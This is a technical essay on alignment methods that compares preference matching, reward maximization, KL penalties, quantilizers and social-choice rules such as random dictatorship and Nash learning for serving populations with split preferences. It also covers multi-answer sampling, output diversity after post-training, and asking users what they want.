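A more serious objection is that a matching policy gives every answer some probability, because exp(r) is positive however low the reward. A maximizing policy produces a disastrous answer only if the reward model scores it highest, whereas a matching policy occasionally produces one even when the reward model correctly scores it far below the good answers.

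Under matching, even a rare disastrous answer is likely to appear eventually. If its reward is 6.9 below that of the only good answer, matching produces it about once in 1,000 times. The chance that it appears at least once is 9.5% in 100 answers, 63% in 1,000 and 99.995% in 10,000. If a million people ask the question, about 1,000 will get the disastrous answer. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with the same risk, has a 63% chance of making at least one disastrous choice.

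The disastrous answer's reward would have to be 20.7 below the good answer's to reduce the risk to one in a billion. If there were 1,000 disastrous answers, each one's reward would have to be 27.6 below. A reward model is unlikely to learn such gaps from comparisons, because votes don't record how much worse the rejected answer is.

Whether matching is safer than maximizing therefore depends on where the reward model's errors are. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has one good answer and one disastrous answer. The reward model scores the disastrous answer one point above the good one on a single prompt, and seven points below it on all the others. Maximizing then produces one disastrous answer, while matching produces about ten, nearly all of them on prompts where the reward model ranked the answers correctly.

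### Staying close to trusted behavior

Two other methods limit optimization by comparing the system with a source of answers that the developer already trusts. One is the KL penalty, used with a reference model that rarely produces dangerous answers. The other is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. A 1% quantilizer picks from the top 1%, which makes each of those actions 100 times as probable as in the trusted distribution. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy can guarantee a lower cap on expected cost without giving up some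 expected utility.

The table compares the methods in a case with 1,000 harmless answers and one disastrous answer. The harmless answers all score 0 and are equally likely under the reference model, which gives the disastrous answer one time in a billion. The quantilizer breaks ties at random.

| How often the system gives the disastrous answer | It scores −5 | It scores 5 | It scores 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
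| Maximizing | Never | Always | Always |
| Matching | 1 in 150,000 | 13% | Almost always |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1 in 150 billion | 1 in 7 million | Almost always |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Almost never | Almost always | Almost always |
| 1% quantilizer | Never | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

A KL penalty with β = 1 does far better than matching when the disastrous answer scores −5 or 5, because the system starts with a very low probability of giving that answer. In Brekelmans and colleagues' terms, the penalty insures against an answer being overrated by up to β × ln(1/p), where p is the answer's probability under the reference model. This limit is 0.69β for an answer the reference model gives half the time and 20.7β for one it gives once in a billion times. The protection is therefore greatest for unusual answers, which annotators have seldom judged. It is much weaker at the low values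 of β that developers typically use.

The amount of protection can also depend on how much data there is. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify an increase of about 2.3. Preference matching has no setting for adjusting protection to the amount of data.

But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that, under certain independence assumptions, a KL penalty fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. The KL divergence is an average, so a system can make one answer much more probable while barely increasing the divergence. Raising an answer's probability from one in ten billion to 1% adds only about 0.17 to the divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a score of a million, the expected score rises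 by 10,000.

A quantilizer avoids this problem because it limits the probability of each answer separately. A 1% quantilizer cannot make the disastrous answer more than 100 times as probable as the trusted distribution does, however high that answer scores. Best-of-N has a similar limit because it can choose a bad answer only if that answer is among the N samples. With 100 samples, no answer becomes more than 100 times as probable.

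According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because the limits on how much more probable a quantilizer can make an action multiply when steps depend on one another. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as probable. Small risks also add up over many users, as they do with matching. At a rate of one disaster per 10 million answers, a billion answers would produce about 100 disasters.

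Matching does better than a KL penalty or a quantilizer when the reference is less reliable than the reward model. Suppose the reference in the table gives the disastrous answer 1% of the time and the reward model scores that answer 5. A system with a KL penalty of β = 1 then gives the disastrous answer about 60% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer always gives it. Matching still gives it 13% of the time, because it does not use the reference.

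None of this protection depends on giving a minority its share. If a trusted model gives A and B equally often and A has the higher reward, a quantilizer that picks from the top half always gives A, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. Protection doesn't always require randomness either. Aouad and colleagues mention lowering scores to allow for uncertainty and combining several reward models as other defenses. A system that uses either can still give everyone the answer with the highest adjusted score.

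## Giving groups influence in proportion to their size

Fairness can be a reason for an AI system to mix its answers in proportion to preference shares. If 30% of people prefer answer B, one can argue that they are owed 30% of the influence over what the system answers, even if fewer people then get the answer they want. Most other reasons for mixing answers lead to proportions based on other things, such as the chance of rain or the capacity of a road.

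### Drawing one person at random

An AI system can give everyone equal influence by drawing one person at random from the population each time it gets a question and giving the answer that person ranks first. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. If 70% of people rank A first, the system gives A with probability 0.7, so random dictatorship is the same as preference matching on first choices.

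This rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. A person's ranking matters only if the system draws that person, and in that case they do best if they ranked their real favorite first.

RLHF lacks this property. Without a KL penalty, it picks the answer with the highest Borda score, which is its average share of the vote against each other answer. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The Borda scores are 65% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C, so RLHF always gives A. If B's supporters falsely rank A last, A's score falls to 42.5% and RLHF always gives B. Under random dictatorship, the same lie doesn't change the odds, because B's supporters still rank B first.

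Random dictatorship also keeps B's share the same when someone adds a paraphrase of A. In the 70/30 case, the two versions of A split its 70% and B keeps its 30%. With Bradley–Terry shares, B would fall to 18%.

A 1977 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard makes the link between honesty and matching much stronger. It covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more answers into probabilities, with any ranking allowed. Among these rules, only random dictatorships, which draw one person at random and choose that person's top answer, are both strategyproof and certain to choose an answer that everyone ranks first. Some people can have a greater chance of being drawn than others, so a developer who also wants to treat everyone alike has to make the chances equal, which gives exact matching.

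But the theorem doesn't help in the original 70/30 case, because majority rule is also strategyproof when there are only two answers, since nobody gains by voting for the answer they like less. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that other strategyproof rules also exist when preferences have a restricted form. They study people whose preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features and who choose between two answers at a time. Deciding each choice by majority vote is then strategyproof.

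They also prove that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that randomizes its answers can give everyone the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship, or come as close as the developer likes. They find that RLHF behaves much like a random dictatorship too. This is because the model they call RLHF does preference matching, which means it chooses between two answers with the probabilities that its fitted rewards predict instead of maximizing those rewards.

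Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the maximum total benefit. But on the language-model data, from 2,387 annotators, both random dictatorship and maximizing the total left some people worse off than a coin toss between the two responses would have. A third rule maximized the total while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. This protected those people directly but lowered the average somewhat, and it didn't give anyone a proportional share.

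### Equal chances of what?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about rescues. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five others might toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance of survival. In *The Individualist Lottery* (2004), Jens Timmermann proposed that the rescuer instead draw one of the six at random and save that person, along with anyone in the same place, which gives the group of five a 5/6 chance.

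Tossing a coin between two answers and drawing a person at random to choose one both treat people equally, but they lead to different policies for an AI system. The coin toss gives everyone the same chance of getting the answer they prefer. The random draw gives everyone the same chance of deciding the answer, so a member of a 70% majority has a 70% chance of getting the answer they prefer, and a member of the minority has a 30% chance. Someone who wants proportional chances has to explain why people should have an equal chance of deciding the answer rather than an equal chance of getting the one they prefer.

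One argument for proportional influence comes from voting. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Ben Saunders (2010) defends lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Every voter has the same chance of being decisive, and a permanent minority sometimes wins. A defender of majority rule can reply that majority rule also counts every vote equally, and that a minority has no right to win merely because it keeps losing.

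The philosopher John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when a good cannot be divided, a chance of getting it partly makes up for not getting it. But a claim is something a person is owed, which is more than a wish, and probably no one has a claim to be told to drink tea. Broome also accepts that fairness can give way when it would reduce the total good too much. This is the usual objection to Timmermann's lottery, because one time in six it leaves five people to die in order to save one.

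### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Kim and colleagues illustrate what they think is wrong with current methods with a population in which slightly more than half, 50% plus a small amount ε, prefers A and the rest prefer B. RLHF without a KL penalty always gives A, but if ε becomes slightly negative, it always gives B. Almost half the people have no influence on the answer, and a tiny error in the data can reverse it. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer A and a developer asks 1,000 of them, there is only about a 51% chance that the sample has a majority for A.

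Nash learning from human feedback, a more recent method, makes the same jump. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer, and the policy that produced it wins. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

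Despite its name, a maximal lottery often involves no chance. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the policy that always gives that answer beats every other policy. With two answers and no tie, one has a majority, so Nash learning never randomizes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward beats all the others, so Nash learning doesn't randomize there either unless answers tie for first place.

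A maximal lottery randomizes when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another by majority vote. The maximal lottery, which no other policy beats, gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

These probabilities come from the sizes of the majorities and don't match the shares of first choices, which are 40%, 35% and 25%. B is the second most common first choice, but the system gives it least often.

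Cycles can also arise when people lie about their preferences. Suppose answer A has 34.3% of first choices, B 32.3% and C 33.3%, and each group is indifferent between the two answers it doesn't favor. Nash learning always gives A. If C's supporters pretend to prefer B to A, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. Nash learning then gives C about 94% of the time, although only a third of people support it. The case is from Kim and colleagues, with numbers filled in.

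### Why changing the payoff does not produce matching

The game could use a payoff other than the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Shi and colleagues prove that a game always selects any answer that beats all the others if the payoff for a majority win is at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a loss is lower than for a tie. Most natural payoffs meet both conditions, so they give A to everyone when preferences split 51/49.

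They then prove that no smooth function of pairwise preferences, used as the payoff, makes the target policy the game's only solution for every possible target. The theorem assumes that an answer's payoff against itself is a fixed number, and that its payoff against another answer depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, which is what a pairwise vote reveals under the Bradley–Terry model.

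A unique solution that uses every answer must earn the same average payoff against each of them. This sets one condition per answer, and no single function of pairwise ratios can meet all the conditions for every set of shares.

Shi and colleagues mention an exception in which the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible answers. An answer's payoff is n − 1 against itself and, against another answer, minus the ratio of that answer's target probability to its own. If the targets are 70% for A and 30% for B, A's payoff is 1 against A and −3/7 against B, while B's is −7/3 against A and 1 against B. The matching policy, which gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, averages zero against both A (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 7/3) and B (−0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1).

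A developer could use this payoff for a question with ten possible answers. It is much less practical for free text, which has too many responses unless the developer first groups them by the opinion they express. The theorem also applies only to games of this type. In theory, a developer can still match Bradley–Terry shares by adding entropy to the expected reward, as Xiao and colleagues do.

### Estimating shares from comparisons

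Kim and colleagues take a different approach. They begin with two requirements, or axioms, for a rule that turns preferences into probabilities.

Population-proportional alignment requires a system to give each answer with probability at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is greater than zero. If α is 1, the probabilities must equal the shares exactly. If α is 0.5 and 30% of people rank B first, the system must give B at least 15% of the time.

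Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favorite answer above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore make its favorite answer certain only if it includes everyone.

Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms in their strongest form, while RLHF and Nash learning satisfy neither, whatever the values of α and γ₁. But random dictatorship requires data on first choices, and developers usually have only pairwise comparisons. These do not determine the shares of first choices, as the earlier example of two populations with identical votes showed.

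Pairwise comparisons can lose a lot of information about how many people favor each answer. Suppose there are ten answers and every pairwise vote is a tie. No answer has an advantage, so a cautious rule gives each one 10% of the time. But half the people may rank A first while the other half rank it last. A's proportional share is then 50%, and it gets only a fifth of that. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of answers. When the list of answers is short, asking people for their favorite would avoid the problem.

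Their algorithm uses the fact that an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest share of the vote against any rival. Call this limit u_i for answer i. The algorithm gives each answer the probability

π_i = u_i / Σ_j u_j

In the two populations with identical votes, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the algorithm gives A 50% of the time, B 25% and C 25%. Every answer gets at least three quarters of its share in both populations. B gets 25% even in the population where nobody ranks it first, because the votes can't be used to tell the two populations apart. With two answers, the limits equal the shares, so the algorithm matches the shares exactly.

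A group can still gain by lying, but if its share is w, it cannot raise its answer's probability above (1 + w)/2. For a group of 30%, this limit is 65%.

A developer can also move the policy towards the majority's choice by multiplying each u_i by exp(s × u_i) before dividing by the total. Setting s to 0 gives the original algorithm. With a 70/30 split, A's probability is 78% when s is 1 and 99% when s is 10. As s grows, the policy approaches always giving the answer that beats every other answer, if there is one. A compromise is unavoidable because no rule can always give the majority's answer and also reserve a share for the minority.

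Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on simulated preferences. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors. In two others, GPT-4.1 simulated a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% that wanted different levels of expertise or different degrees of friendliness. The table shows results for the method with s at 0. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the policy's answer to a baseline, which is a random movie in the movie test and the untrained model's answer in the others. The last column is the lowest ratio, across all answers, of the share an answer received to its proper share.

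| Test | Method | Win rate | Smallest fraction of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Movies | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Movies | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colors | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Colors | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| Friendliness | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Friendliness | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |

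The movie results show a drawback of proportionality: people preferred the proportional policy's choice to a random movie only 60% of the time. But the method resisted manipulation. On average, a group that lied about its preferences raised its favorite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method with s set to 1.

The language-model results are weaker. With only two groups, the method should give each group almost exactly its share of influence, but on expertise the worse-served group got a seventh of its share, hardly more than under DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors GPT-4.1 made when sorting responses into groups hid some of the effect.

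### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge training methods by how well they serve people on average. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable average utility.

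They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are that person's utilities multiplied by c, a number that measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Nash learning's distortion is then

(c/2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

With c = 5, a person with the largest possible gap makes the right choice 99.3% of the time, and the distortion is about 2.5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers.

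For example, suppose 20% of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When c is 5, the minority's strong votes for A almost exactly balance the majority's weak votes against it, so every pairwise vote is close to a tie. Slightly adjusting the numbers makes the ties exact, and then no one could tell from the data that A has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer.

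RLHF does worse than Nash learning. For large c, its distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with c when training must also keep the model close to a reference model. One cause is that the fitted rewards depend on which answers people compared most often, and training may not allow the model to give those answers.

Random dictatorship has a different weakness. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of answers, while Nash learning's does not depend on it. For example, suppose 100 people each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values one further answer at 0.9. If people always name their real favorite, random dictatorship yields an average value of 0.01, while the shared answer would yield 0.9.

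Low distortion for the whole population doesn't guarantee low distortion for each group within it. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compared policies using people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have given 1.28 times as much utility as Nash learning did. Their method reduced this ratio to 1.08, but it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to.

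### When a compromise exists

The main objection to matching on first choices is that it can miss a compromise everyone likes. Suppose 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B. Each person values their own group's answer at 1 and the other group's at 0, but everyone values a compromise at 0.9. A matching system never gives the compromise because nobody ranks it first.

| Policy | Member of the 55% group | Member of the 45% group | Average |
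|---|---|---|---|
| Matching first choices | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Always the compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Everyone expects to do better under the compromise than under matching. This is a serious problem for an argument from fairness, because even the minority it is meant to protect would vote against matching. Random dictatorship never gives an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer, but everyone can still prefer a fixed answer to the lottery as a whole.

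Majority voting also fails to select the compromise, because 55% of people prefer A to it. Kim and colleagues' algorithm selects the compromise 31% of the time, but only because the pairwise votes are consistent with many people ranking it first.

Random errors in people's choices can help here. A's supporters barely prefer A to the compromise, so they will often pick the compromise by mistake. B's supporters will rarely pick A over the compromise. If c is 5, the compromise gets 65% of the vote against A and 71% against B, and both RLHF and Nash learning select it.

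*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes another way to look for an answer that many people can accept. A jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks a varied set of candidate answers, and a voting rule then picks one. The choice of voting rule matters because a rule that uses only rankings can't account for how close the compromise comes to each person's favorite.

A rule that does use this information is to maximize the product of everyone's satisfaction. This is the Nash bargaining rule that Garrabrant applies to conflicting values. If x is the satisfaction of someone in the larger group and y that of someone in the smaller, the rule maximizes

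x^0.55 × y^0.45

Without a compromise, each person's satisfaction is the probability of getting their answer, and the rule produces exact matching, as it did in the 70/30 case. The system gives A 55% of the time. (Kelly's gambler bets in proportion to the probabilities for the same mathematical reason.)

Now add the compromise. Always giving it makes both x and y equal to 0.9, so the product is 0.9, compared with 0.50 for matching. Mixing in a little of A doesn't help. For each unit of probability moved from the compromise to A, x rises by 0.1 and y falls by 0.9, so the logarithm of the product changes by

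0.55 × 0.1/0.9 − 0.45 × 0.9/0.9 = −0.39

Moving probability to B lowers the logarithm by 0.50 per unit. The best policy is therefore always to give the compromise, with no randomness.

The product rule falls back on matching when no acceptable compromise exists, and how good a compromise has to be depends on the split. At 55/45, the rule always gives the compromise if everyone values it at 0.55 or more, never gives it if they value it at 0.5 or less, and mixes it with A in between. At 70/30, everyone has to value the compromise at 0.7 or more for the rule to always give it.

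The product rule has its own drawbacks. Multiplying one group's utilities by ten doesn't change the best policy, so the rule ignores how much is at stake for each group. It also needs utilities that pairwise votes don't provide, and people can gain by misreporting their utilities. If the smaller group claims to value the compromise at only 0.3, the rule chooses B 21% of the time and the compromise 79%. That group's real satisfaction rises from 0.9 to 0.92, while the larger group's falls to 0.71. Random dictatorship prevents this kind of lie because it uses only first choices, but for the same reason it never chooses the compromise.

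### What a chance is worth to someone who loses

A user who gets advice that is bad for them may reasonably ask what good a 30% chance of better advice did them. The loser of a public lottery can at least watch the draw and know that it was fair, but a chatbot user sees only one answer and has no sign that a draw took place.

A decision that binds everyone also differs from an answer to one person. If a town names a park by drawing a ballot at random, the person whose ballot is drawn gets the name they wanted. But if 70% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and the chatbot matches that split, each user gets the answer preferred by a randomly drawn user. Of every 100 users, about 30 get B, and about 21 of those prefer A. Giving B to those 21 users satisfies nobody's claim to B, unless the minority is owed a share of the answers other people get.

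The case for proportional chances is stronger when one answer applies to a whole group. For example, an assistant that picks music for a shared office cannot satisfy everyone at once, and the person whose taste it follows benefits.

Repeated use strengthens the case for matching, because a minority that might gain nothing from a chance of winning one choice will probably win some of many. Suppose the office assistant makes 100 choices, and the same 30% of people are in the minority each time. They never get their way if the assistant maximizes, but they get it about 30 times if it matches. Under matching, their chance of losing all of the first ten choices is only 2.8%.

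It matters, though, whether the same people keep losing.

| 100 choices, each with a 70/30 split | Maximizing | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same minority each time: majority member | 100 | 70 |
| Same minority each time: minority member | 0 | 30 |
| Membership changes evenly: every person | 70 | 58 |

If everyone is in the minority equally often, maximizing already shares the benefits equally, and matching leaves each person with 12 fewer choices they like. Proportional chances help only when some people are in the minority much more often than others.

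Even then, taking turns works better than drawing lots. The assistant can follow the minority's taste on exactly 30 of the 100 choices, which removes the risk of an unlucky run. It can also choose the 30 that matter most to the minority. Suppose 30 of the choices are worth five units each to a minority member and the other 70 are worth one each, while all 100 are worth one each to a majority member. Drawing lots gives the minority member 66 units on average. Following the minority on its 30 most valued choices gives that person 150 units, and a majority member still gets 70.

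## Offering several answers or learning who is asking

An office can play only one piece of music at a time, but a chatbot can show a user several answers and let them keep the one they like. Someone who wants answer B then loses nothing when answer A appears beside it. This changes which policy satisfies the most people, and in one case the best policy is to match preference shares exactly.

### The best mixture for several draws

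Suppose a fraction p of people prefer A and the rest prefer B. The system draws k answers independently, each of which is A with probability q, and the user keeps the best one. A user who prefers A misses out only if all k draws produce B, which has probability (1 − q)^k. The share of people who get the answer they prefer is therefore

1 − p(1 − q)^k − (1 − p)q^k

With one draw, this is a straight line in q, so the best policy is always to give A. With two or more, the derivative is zero at the best q, so p(1 − q)^(k−1) = (1 − p)q^(k−1). The best odds of drawing A are then

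q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(k − 1))

With two draws the exponent is 1, and the best policy matches the preference shares, as it did for an agent with two tries and no memory. With three draws, the policy's best odds are the square root of the population's odds. As k grows, the exponent approaches zero and the best mixture approaches an even split. The table shows the results when 70% of people prefer A.

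| Draws | Best probability of A | People served by the best mixture | By matching | By always giving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 89% | 88% | 70% |
| 5 | 55% | 97% | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 52% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 70% |

If preferences split 60/40 and a system draws two answers independently, matching gives 76% of people at least one answer they prefer, compared with 60% for maximizing. Choosing each answer by coin toss reaches 75%, so 15 of the 16 percentage points gained over maximizing come from mixing the answers in any proportion.

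Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, apply the same formula to a model that makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, with p as the probability that an answer is correct rather than the share of people who prefer it. They prove upper and lower limits on the probability the model should put on its top answer, and both limits fall as the number of attempts grows.

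With two draws, matching preference shares is optimal when there are two possible answers, but not generally when there are three or more. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B and 10% prefer C. Let p_i be the share of people who prefer answer i, q_i the chance of giving that answer on each draw, and k the number of draws. In the best mixture, p_i(1 − q_i)^(k−1) is the same for every answer used. With two draws, the best mixture gives A with probability 2/3 on each draw, B with probability 1/3, and never C. This serves 70% of people, compared with 67.6% for matching. The best mixture also omits C with three draws, but with four it gives C a chance of about 11% on each draw.

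### Universal alignment

Most questions have far more than two possible answers, and a developer may not know the shares. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng ask what a system that gives k answers can guarantee for any population. They measure this by win rate, the probability that a random person likes at least one of the k answers as much as a rival system's single answer. A family of policies is universally aligned if its win rate against every possible rival approaches 100% as k grows.

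The best possible guarantee for a system that offers k answers is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 with one answer, 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine. No system can guarantee more, because people might like all answers equally and pick at random from those in front of them. The rival's answer would then win one time in k + 1, whatever the system's k answers are.

Drawing k answers from the equilibrium policy of a game with k + 1 players attains this rate. Each player gives one answer and wins if a random person prefers it to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most one time in k + 1, and no player could win more often by switching to another policy. A rival that faces k draws from the equilibrium policy is in the same position as a player who has switched, so it also wins at most one time in k + 1.

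With a 70/30 split and k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives A about 60% of the time, whereas preference matching would give it 70% of the time. A player who gives A wins if the person prefers A and both other players give B, which has probability 0.7(1 − q)², where q is the probability that each other player gives A. A player who gives B wins with probability 0.3q². These are equal when q is about 0.60. Matching would satisfy slightly more people, but the equilibrium policy does better against its worst rival.

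When a system gives k answers, the guarantee protects only groups that make up more than 1/(k + 1) of the population. The system must sometimes give such a group's favorite answer. A 30% minority is therefore unprotected when the system gives two answers but protected when it gives three.

Nash learning finds a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is the best possible guarantee for a system that gives one answer, but offering more answers may not improve it. If 51% of people prefer A, Nash learning always gives A, so drawing 100 answers produces 100 copies of A and doesn't help the other 49%. Cai and Zheng prove that for any margin, however small, there is a population in which Nash learning's win rate stays within that margin of one half, no matter how many answers it draws.

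But if the user sees only one draw, a policy with the best guarantee for nine draws has a guaranteed win rate of only 1/10, compared with 1/2 for Nash learning. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested their method on language models. They also assume that the user, or a program acting for the user, picks the best answer from the set, although few people want to read nine answers.

### How post-training affects repeated draws

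Whether repeated draws help depends on how varied a model's answers still are after training. For problems with a correct answer, researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models' reasoning was valid on most of the hard problems that the researchers checked by hand, so lucky guessing doesn't fully explain the result.

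A run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, but success in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, can do more damage. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to answer mathematics problems without showing its reasoning, four passes through the data produced these results:

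| | After one pass | After four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 1 attempt | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Success in 256 attempts | 65.2% | 44.5% |

The model had become too confident in answers that were often wrong, so further attempts mostly repeated the same mistakes. Training it to succeed at least once in many attempts reduced the problem.

This loss can be avoided. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both one attempt and 256 when a teacher model helps the student with problems near or beyond the limit of the student's ability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a hybrid that adopts only some of the trained model's choices solved 72.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the original. Its single-attempt success rate was only about one point below the trained model's.

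However, success on mathematics problems is an imperfect guide to variety, because a better pass@k does not prove that a model has kept its range of answers (*What pass@k Cannot Measure*, 2026). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety more directly in Olmo 3, an open family of models. Sixteen answers to the same prompt contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and about 1.8 after it. The wording often stayed varied while the meaning converged. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety in meaning.

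The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety in supervised training, where its examples came from only two other models. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of theirs on average, so maximizing reward was not the main cause of the loss. A developer who wants several sampled answers to represent several groups has to check the training examples as well as the reward.

### Listing answers on purpose

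Independent draws are an inefficient way to offer a choice. If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, two draws that match those shares produce the same answer twice 58% of the time. A system that lists both A and B gives every user the answer they prefer.

Coordination can help even if each draw must give A 70% of the time. The best arrangement shows A and B together 60% of the time and two copies of A otherwise, which serves 88% of people, compared with 79% with independent draws. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) derives a general limit on such gains. If k is large and each of k draws has a 1/k chance of success, independent draws produce at least one success about 63% of the time, while perfectly coordinated draws could always produce one.

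Listing is also better when there isn't room for every answer. With the 60/30/10 split, a list of A and B serves 90% of people, compared with 70% for the best pair of independent draws. The system needs no randomness because it lists the most popular first choices.

Language models can offer answers that reflect different values if someone asks them to. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. People varied widely in whether they preferred answers with secular or traditional values, and in how much they valued self-expression compared with economic and physical security. The models nearly always gave secular answers that favored self-expression. The table shows how often a set of four answers included at least one with the values the models usually neglected.

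| Values in the answer | Four independent draws | Four answers from one request for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Economic and physical security | 30% | 53% |

The models could produce the missing answers even though the request didn't mention these particular values, but they did not do so by default. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

When a model writes several answers in a list, it can avoid repeating earlier ones. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that listing produced more variety than independent draws, at similar quality and with the same computing budget. But *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that variety soon stopped growing when training rewarded only the quality of the answers in a list, even though the model could avoid repetition.

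In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses for a patient. They compared it with a version trained to give one diagnosis, which they sampled three times.

| | Three separate draws | One list of three |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of correct diagnoses | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Tokens used | 1,191 | 677 |
| Accuracy of a single answer (the first, for the list) | 50% | 42% |

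The list took less compute to produce and covered more diagnoses, but its first answer was less reliable, which matters to a user who reads no further. On programming problems, however, the first answer in the list was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a separate draw.

### Asking the user

A system that asks what the user wants needs to give only one answer. If users split 70/30 between two answers, asking helps the 30 in 100 who would otherwise get the wrong one, but it takes up everyone's time. Asking is better than always giving the more popular answer if the inconvenience to each person is less than 30% of the value of getting the right answer. With a 99/1 split, the limit is 1%, so the system should usually just answer.

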